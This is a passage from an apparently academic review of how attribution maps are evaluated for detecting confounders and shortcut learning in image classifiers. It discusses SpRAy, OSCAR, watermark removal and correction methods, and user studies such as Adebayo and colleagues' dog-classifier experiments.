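When a confounder occurs naturally in the data, there is no reference mask showing which pixels a correct attribution map should highlight. Researchers can instead select training images so that the confounder predicts the label well in one model's training set and poorly in another's. They can also act on the maps, for instance by suppressing what they highlight, and measure whether the model becomes more accurate on images where the confounder no longer predicts the label.

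### Chest radiographs

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs. The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters that tell left from right), arrows and other annotations, and gave importance to the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The positive and negative images came from different collections. The style of the markers differed between the collections, and arrows occurred in only one, so a network could tell positive from negative images by recognising their source. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that the edges and outlines mattered because patients' positions also differed between collections.

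Comparing the collections is enough to show that the markers were informative, but showing with maps that the networks used them is harder. White letters on a dark background are very conspicuous, and when Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags in radiographs, even the clean models' maps moderately resembled the reference mask. Training a network on data with the same markers in both classes would have shown how often the maps highlight uninformative letters. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, however, DeGrave and colleagues also looked for shortcuts using generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

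*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports similar maps. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, while finer gradient maps also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The paper describes these as "possibly" a sign of shortcuts. That caution seems right, because it examined only COVID-19 patients whom the network had classified correctly, so we can't tell whether the same tube would stand out just as much in a patient without the disease. A breathing tube may also be informative, because doctors insert it in severely ill patients. A network that relied on breathing tubes could do well in other hospitals and still be useless for early diagnosis.

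Some researchers look for confounders without attribution maps. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) uses a generative model to produce synthetic radiographs as explanations. A radiologist searched these images for confounders such as catheters, and three radiologists then annotated real radiographs, many of which contained the same confounders. This confirms that the catheters were not artifacts of the generative model. However, a catheter is a confounder only if it is more common with the disease than without it, and another network trained on the same data might not use it.

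### Summaries of many maps

A natural confounder may appear in only a small share of images, so a developer could look at dozens of maps without seeing it. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the maps automatically:

1. Compute an LRP map $h_i$ for every image, usually within one class.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and keep only the links between close neighbours.
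3. Form the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of their row sums. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a few coordinates that place similar maps close together.
4. Group the images by these coordinates, and have a person inspect each group.

If a network classifies some horse images by a watermark in the corner and the rest by the horse's shape, the attribution maps for the two sets of images should form separate groups.

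Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied SpRAy to photographs of skin lesions, in which plasters are more common next to benign lesions and rulers next to malignant ones. When they clustered the pixel maps, pictures with a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view formed a group, because the circle is always in the same place. Pictures with rulers formed a group only when the researchers clustered the relevance scores of an intermediate layer, keeping the highest score in each channel and discarding its position. Some strong shortcuts never appeared as outliers, because when the network often relies on an artifact, the resulting maps are typical.

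Such a group does not prove that the network relies on the ruler. LRP scores depend on the activations, and two pictures with rulers produce similar activations whether or not later layers use them. A smaller finding has the same problem. When Pahde and colleagues used LRP to locate the microscope circle, the maps highlighted mainly its border. They took the border to be the part the models respond to, but a method that favours edges would produce the same maps.

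In their experiment with watermarked zebras, Hinns and Martens ranked named image parts in Segment Attribution Tables. These tables do not depend on a part's position, because a segmentation model outlines each part wherever it appears. Hinns and Martens average the scores over each part before taking the absolute value, so random positive and negative scores largely cancel, whereas in the relative importance on the watermark (RIW) such scores add up. They also had to enlarge every outline by two pixels because the highest scores tended to lie on the edges of the parts.

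In their action photographs, described earlier, the usual setting of each action is a natural confounder. Across six tables, one for each of three actions in each of two networks, the person ranked first in importance only once. Rock, water and sea were generally less important in the network that was also trained on other settings. But that network was trained on additional cropped and flipped images too, so the result is only suggestive evidence that the other settings caused the change.

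### Rank profiles from three models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, add the balanced model that most medical studies lack. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model has learned a shortcut linked to a sensitive attribute such as sex:

1. Train a balanced model to predict the label from data in which the label is about equally frequent for both values of the attribute.
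2. Train an attribute model on the same images to predict the attribute itself. The third model is the one under test.
3. Compute an attribution map from each model for every test image. Divide the maps into regions, average the scores in each region, and rank the regions within each image.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives one rank profile per model.
5. Correlate the profiles of the tested model and the attribute model, after removing from both what the balanced model's profile predicts.

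Step 5 is a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are the ordinary correlations between the profiles of the tested model ($T$), the attribute model ($A$) and the balanced model ($B$), it equals

$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Controlling for the balanced model's profile is meant to remove whatever all three models' maps have in common, which would include importance given to conspicuous structures, but it removes only part of it. Suppose that no model has learned a shortcut and that every profile is the same pattern plus independent noise, so that each pair correlates at 0.8. The partial correlation is then $0.8/1.8 = 0.44$ instead of zero, because the balanced model's profile is a noisy measure of the common pattern. When all three correlations equal $r$, the partial correlation is $r/(1+r)$, which cannot exceed 0.5,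 but it can be higher if the balanced model's profile is noisier than the other two. A positive partial correlation therefore does not by itself prove that a model has learned a shortcut.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR with hair colour and gender in celebrity portraits (CelebA), fluid around the lungs and sex in chest radiographs (CheXpert), and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans (ADNI). The attributes are natural, but the researchers created strong associations by selecting the training images. In the most confounded portrait set, 4,975 of 5,000 blond people were women and 4,975 of 5,000 others were men. With Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlations were as follows:

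| Data | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | As the association weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 | Fell below zero |
| CheXpert | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 | Fell towards zero |
| ADNI | 0.89 | not tested | Fell |

The last column is the most important evidence. For the portraits and radiographs, the researchers raised the share of training images that broke the rule, such as blond men, from 0.5% to 40% in steps. Accuracy rose in the worst of the four groups defined by label and attribute, which confirms that the models relied less on the shortcut, and the partial correlation fell. Reading the attribute from the activations of the network's last layers would not have revealed this, because a simple classifier could predict gender from them almost as well after balanced training (AUROC 0.972) as after the most confounded training (0.982).

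This is compatible with the finding that attribution maps look much alike for confounded and balanced networks. For the radiographs, the ordinary correlation between the tested model and the attribute model hardly changed as the association weakened. The change appeared only after the balanced model's profile was removed. Clark and colleagues also found a small, consistent difference between confounded and balanced networks. Training does affect the maps, but a person looking at one model's maps cannot separate its effects from everything else the maps mark as important. OSCAR also benefited from using medians over about a thousand images and from using Grad-CAM, which had responded well to differences in training in Yang and Kim's benchmark. Other tests, with LRP and with a vision transformer, gave similar results.

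The negative values for the portraits are harder to interpret. Achara and colleagues think the tested models had begun to avoid regions linked to gender. But as the training data approach balance, the tested model's profile becomes more like the balanced model's, leaving little variation to correlate. If the two profiles correlate at 0.98, the partial correlation describes only the remaining 4% of the variance in the tested model's profile. The significance tests also deserve little weight, because they shuffle the regions as if they were independent, even though Grad-CAM's coarse grid gives neighbouring regions similar scores.

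OSCAR needs labels for the attribute, so someone must already suspect that the model uses it as a shortcut. It also needs a balanced model, and anyone who can train one can usually detect the shortcut by comparing accuracy between groups. OSCAR adds an indication of where the shortcut lies, by mapping each region's contribution to the partial correlation. For strongly confounded portrait models, the map highlighted the lower face, and it shifted towards the hair as the association weakened. For radiographs, the contributions were spread widely, which Achara and colleagues tentatively connect with shadows from breast tissue, though there is no independent way to check that location.

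### Acting on the maps

Repair provides such a check, since suppressing the right regions should improve accuracy on data where the association is broken. But like any test that uses only a confounded model, it cannot reveal false positives.

Achara and colleagues used their region scores to reweight the last feature maps of the confounded models, without retraining, in regions linked to the attribute and regions linked to the balanced model. For the ResNet50 trained on portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. When the same scores were moved to random places, accuracy averaged 21%, so their location mattered. For InceptionV3, worst-group accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, compared with 27% with random maps. On radiographs, it rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other.

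The maps could have been right despite the failure on radiographs, because suppressing a shortcut that overlaps with the signs of disease suppresses those signs too. The success on portraits depended on more than finding the shortcut. The reweighting also used the regions that mattered to the balanced model, mainly the hair, and the researchers chose its strength using labelled faces from a balanced set. Someone with these resources could use the balanced model instead.

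### Correction with labels from clustered maps

Many correction methods need to know which training images contain the confounder. If SpRAy could supply these labels, attribution maps would have a practical use even if nobody could read them reliably. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026. They compared four methods that need such labels:

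- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced subset.
- Group DRO gives more weight to groups of images with high errors.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that distinguishes images with the confounder, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in one class had one value of the confounder, and 98% in the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was imbalanced. The exception was a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the researchers used with its natural imbalance. In that set, the label is the stage of development and the confounder is size.

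The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four groups defined by class and confounder. The two columns for corrected models show averages over the four methods, calculated from the published results.

| Data and confounder | Uncorrected | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| Squares, background brightness (asymmetric) | 68.1 | 82.2 | 78.1 |
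| Smiling, watermark opacity (symmetric) | 51.3 | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| Breast cancer tissue, hospital colour cast (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Follicles, size | 72.5 | 79.6 | 74.2 |

SpRAy labels helped in every row of the table, but on the two medical datasets they gave less than a third of the improvement that true labels did. The table omits the four of nine dataset versions for which SpRAy produced no labels good enough to use, including both in which gender was the confounder for hair colour.

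The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness, with three errors in 1,000 images. For the watermark, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the rare group with an opaque mark, but only six belonged there. This is surprising because SpRAy's original success was detecting a watermark. But here every image had a watermark, which varied only in opacity, and each rare group contained only ten images.

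Even the usable labels depended on knowledge that a developer would not normally have. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand after trying many settings, knowing which confounder they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. SpRAy also grouped images by features they had not been looking for, such as a black bar across some tissue images and the background colour of portraits. The black bar occurred in only one class and may have been a real shortcut, but it was also very conspicuous, and the groups alone do not show whether the network used it.

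Good labels would not show that the maps reflect the network's shortcut, because correction only requires knowing which images contain the confounder. Maps that partly copy the image could identify those images even if they revealed nothing about the network. Background brightness, the confounder that SpRAy identified best, could be detected this way because it changes almost every pixel. Clustering the images themselves, or the maps of a balanced network, would be a useful control. If either gave equally good labels, the repair would not be evidence that the maps reflect the shortcut.

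Small differences between the results mean little. For the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC reached 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. The validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, so luck largely determined which version of a corrected model the researchers selected.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most successful method overall, with the highest average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. It alters images until the network changes its decision, has a teacher judge whether the true class has changed, and adds the images whose class has not changed to the training data. In the study, it counts as an explanation-based method, but it uses no attribution maps. It also benefited from its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert.

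One can also reverse the test and use attribution maps to measure a repair made by other means. Pahde and colleagues found that correcting networks for planted artifacts raised accuracy on images where the artifact appeared in every class, and reduced the share of LRP relevance on the artifact. This is modest evidence that LRP responds to a network's reliance on an artifact, since the images stayed the same. But some of the reduction follows from the correction method, because P-ClArC removes the artifact's direction from the activations, which leaves LRP less relevance to pass back to the artifact's pixels.

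### Removing watermarks from the training data

Instead of correcting the network, one can clean the images and train a new one. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, did this in October 2026 with a method called DictXAI. It describes each image as a sum of elements from a dictionary, such as short pen strokes:

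$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j + d_0$$

Here $d_j$ is an element, $\alpha_j$ its weight in this image (zero for most elements), and $d_0$ whatever the dictionary cannot reproduce. An attribution method then scores the elements instead of the pixels. With LRP, each element receives a share of every pixel's relevance $R_i$ in proportion to its contribution to that pixel:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_j\, d_{j,i}}{x_i}\, R_i$$

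The researchers added a watermark to every handwritten 6 in the training data. The watermark was a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature, each tested in a separate experiment. They trained networks on these images, removed the elements whose attributions overlapped most with the watermark, and trained new networks on the result. The test images had watermarks equally often on all digits. With DictXAI at its best setting, the new networks came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean images for the stripe, matched them for the dotted line, and came within 0.2 points for the signature.

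Pixel-level LRP had to remove 6% to 10% of the pixels to reach its own best accuracy, compared with 1% to 6% of the dictionary elements. Four other methods, including Shapley values for patches of 4 × 4 pixels, did no better than the uncorrected network on the stripe and the dotted line. Removing pixels or patches left grey areas with sharp borders, while removing dictionary elements left digits that looked almost normal.

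The result is good evidence that a dictionary can separate a watermark from a digit, but weak evidence that attributions can find the watermark, because Schnake and colleagues selected the dictionary elements using a mask of its true position. They describe the mask as a substitute for human oversight, but a person would first have to notice the watermark. One could also use the mask to rank the elements by how much they contribute to the image inside it, without using a network. Schnake and colleagues also determined the best number of elements to remove from the accuracy on test images without the shortcut, which a developer who didn't know about the confounder would not have.

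## Whether people shown attribution maps notice a confounder

A developer usually has no reference mask or second model for comparison. From a few maps, they have to notice that the highlighted area is odd, work out what the model uses there, and decide whether the model is still fit for use. Users can fail at any of these steps even when the method passes every numerical test, so some researchers have tested users as well.

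### Quality testers for dog classifiers

In 2020, after the attribution methods had scored well in their experiment with skies and bamboo forests, Adebayo and colleagues ran a study of 54 people. They recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants had some experience with machine learning. Each participant played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

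The confounded model had learned ten breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. These are the median ratings, with means in brackets:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious background | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants clearly preferred the normal model when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, although some would still have sold the confounded one. When shown Integrated Gradients maps, they rated the confounded model slightly higher on average.

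Participants also saw three models with other defects, such as random training labels, and rejected them more firmly than the confounded model. They mostly justified these rejections by the wrong breed names, so Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on a model's predictions. The researchers add that using dog breeds may have encouraged this, since many people can recognise a wrong breed. Participants saw the confounded model on pictures with the backgrounds it had learned, where its predictions probably did little to reveal the defect, and most of them said that the map did not highlight the part they expected. So people did use the maps when the predictions were no help, but they were still unsure after seeing them.

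No group rated the confounded model without seeing attribution maps, so the low ratings might have been a reaction to strange pictures, such as a pug pasted onto a highway, rather than to the maps. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps did not mark the model down for these pictures, which suggests that the maps made a difference, but they had also given the normal model a mediocre rating.

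### Participants with and without a warning

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants and included the missing control group, which saw only the model's predictions. The other participants also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Half of the participants were told that the model might rely on spurious signals. The question was again whether participants would recommend the model. Their median answers follow, with an asterisk marking statistically significant results.

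| Aid | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Confounded model, no warning | Confounded model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Control (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The control group, which saw no explanations, gave the confounded model a 4 with or without the warning, so the model's predictions alone did not make people distrust it. Unwarned participants who saw any of the three types of explanation gave it a 3. Adebayo and colleagues rightly say that none of these groups rejected the model, but the explanations did lower its rating. The lower rating means little for the training images, because participants who saw them also gave the normal model a 3.

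Among the warned participants, only those with TCAV rejected the confounded model, giving it a median rating of 2. However, they also rated the normal model lower than those with SmoothGrad did, and the two models' median ratings differed by one point with either aid. TCAV's advantage is therefore less clear than the 2 suggests, especially since medians on a five-point scale are coarse. TCAV also tests only for artifacts that someone already suspects, whereas an attribution map can in principle reveal one that nobody suspected.

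### Asking what the model uses

A recommendation is an indirect measure of whether someone has noticed a confounder. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 or 4 can therefore come from someone who saw the problem and didn't mind it.

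Sixt and colleagues instead asked which attributes were relevant to the model. They used a program called Two4Two to generate pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal consists of eight blocks, and the two differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. When the legs are ambiguous, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the animal but provides no information beyond what the legs provide. Background and posture are unrelated to the label.

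To check what the model relied on, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed 42% of the model's predictions, changing the colour 7%, and changing the block shape 4%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant, and background and posture are not.

The simplest aid was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's output. A second group saw counterfactuals, versions of a picture altered step by step so that the model's output changes. A third saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, shown as example pictures with highlighted regions. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. The table shows the percentage of correct ones, where guessing gives 50%:

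| Aid | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, which needs no explanation method. They helped people find the colour bias, but they also led some participants to think the background mattered, because it changed slightly along with the relevant attributes. Of the people who saw the concepts, 81% wrongly thought the background was relevant.

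Sixt and colleagues did not test attribution maps, partly because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A map that highlights the whole animal cannot show which of the two the model uses. Participants had trouble working this out from the highlighted regions in the concept pictures, so they would probably have had the same trouble with attribution maps.

Judging by their written answers, many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. Most of those who did missed the colour bias because they had seen some blue Stretchies. In Clark and colleagues' confounded photographs, a fifth of the cats carried the watermark that was evidence for "dog". Someone who expected a rule without exceptions could dismiss that watermark as irrelevant after seeing a few marked cats, even with a perfect attribution map.

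### A black border and a snowy background

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a study that measured false alarms directly. The researchers trained two image classifiers, only one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and answered yes or no to whether it had affected the prediction. The ratio in the last column is the human counterpart of $P(M \mid U)/P(M \mid \text{not } U)$ in the horse watermark example:

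| Explanation | "Yes" when the model used the border | "Yes" when it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 27.4% | 3.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 1.1 |

Suppose one model in ten relies on such a border. If someone looking at Grad-CAM said that a model did, the probability that it did would rise from 10% to 15%. The same answer based on Integrated Gradients would barely change the probability. Yet the participants with Integrated Gradients were the most confident in their answers.

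Concept Relevance Propagation, the researchers' own method, extends LRP by making a separate map for each of the network's internal channels and adding example pictures that show what the channel responds to. It did much better than the ordinary maps, but a "yes" would still raise the probability only to 27%. Participants also knew about the border in advance, whereas a developer looking for an unknown confounder would not.

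*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging result for ordinary attribution maps. The study used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without maps. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so recognising the animals did not help participants predict them.

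After the third round, people who had seen no maps predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 84.1% for people shown Grad-CAM maps, 78.1% for occlusion and 78.0% for SmoothGrad. These three methods were significantly better than no map over the whole experiment, while the gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were not.

Colin and colleagues also included a control that most such studies lack. One group saw maps of visual salience, computed from the picture without using the model, and reached only 61.4%. The benefit of Grad-CAM therefore did not come simply from showing people a heatmap or marking conspicuous areas. This is good evidence that maps can help people understand a biased model. But the experiment had no unbiased model for comparison, so it did not measure false alarms. The model's many wrong answers must have helped too, since a husky in the snow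 labelled "wolf" is a strong hint. A developer whose test pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures would see few such errors.

No method helped people predict when a standard ImageNet network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows people where to look in an image without showing which feature to look for there, which is a problem when the highlighted parts of both classes look alike. They also found that scores in deletion tests did not predict which methods would help people, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best.

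For text, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports a harder test, in which participants had to name the artifact themselves. Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning looked at reviews that a model had misclassified. They identified the artifact more accurately when the explanation combined influential training examples with the important words in them, but the sample is too small to show how large the advantage is.

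### Simulated users

Studies with people are expensive, so most compare only a few methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes SimEvals for choosing which methods to test. A SimEval trains a machine learning model, the simulated user, on the same information that participants would see and has it answer the same question. If the model cannot learn to answer correctly from a kind of explanation, people probably can't either.

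One task was to tell whether the training data for an income model had a fault that replaced some people's ages with an average. With SHAP scores for 1,000 people, the simulated user was right every time, and workers recruited online were right 67% of the time. With the model's predictions alone, the figures were 67% and 41%. With SHAP scores for only one person, the simulated user was right 63% of the time. A single explanation may therefore contain too little information to reveal a fault in the data, however well someone reads it.

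Chen and colleagues also simulated part of the 2020 dog study, but they could not recreate its spurious backgrounds because the code was not available. For the model trained on wrong labels, the simulated user was more than 95% accurate when given the predictions and 50% to 65% accurate when given attribution maps. The participants who had judged that model by its predictions were therefore using the better evidence.

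A simulated user's success is weaker evidence about people than its failure, because the simulated user can use patterns that people do not see. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, which used attribution maps to distinguish confounded models from clean ones, was in effect a simulated user.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies mostly measure something other than whether people notice a confounder. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from a heatmap and a picture masked to match it. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which 200 people inspected maps without knowing which text prompt had produced them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps sufficiently explained a decision and made them trust it.

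Such measures can give high scores to maps that don't help people detect confounders. A map that always outlines the animal makes the animal easy to name, whether or not the model used it. A map that correctly highlighted only a watermark would score badly on the naming task, and it should lower people's trust.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to the question. Its participants marked spurious concepts for removal from models that base their predictions on recognisable concepts. But the instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow, and the researchers had added possibly spurious concepts to one model's list. The participants had therefore been warned about shortcuts, like the warned group in Adebayo and colleagues' study, and they judged concepts rather than attribution maps.

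### Expertise, task and display

Only studies with people test attribution maps in their intended use, but the results depend heavily on who takes part. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The published medians pool these groups, so experienced developers may have done better than the table suggests. Knowledge of the subject also matters, because a layperson may not know, as a radiologist does, that a hospital's initials have nothing to do with the age of a bone.

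Two4Two avoids differences in prior knowledge by using animals that nobody has seen. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means participants can't use a sense of what ought to matter, which developers rely on. Sixt and colleagues also trained participants with videos, paid a bonus for correct answers, and excluded 145 people from the main study for reasons such as failing the comprehension questions twice. Untrained users would probably do worse.

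The task can make a confounder easier or harder to notice. Grad-CAM helped with the black border, which was known in advance, and with the husky pictures, which included many errors. Adebayo and colleagues' unwarned participants had neither advantage, and their results were among the least encouraging. Their situation is the closest to that of a developer with an unfamiliar model.

How the maps are displayed may explain some of the differences between methods. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, for example, while Integrated Gradients produces scattered points. For the husky classifier, the methods with simpler maps tended to be more useful. But people do not necessarily recognise which maps help them. In the border study, they rated the maps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest. Showing people smoothed Integrated Gradients maps would help separate the effect of the display from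 that of the method.

The wording of the instructions can change the result. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score meant that a measurement contributed to a piece of furniture's high price. Many concluded that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which does not follow. The researchers shortened the definition for the main study so that participants would learn from feedback how to use the scores.
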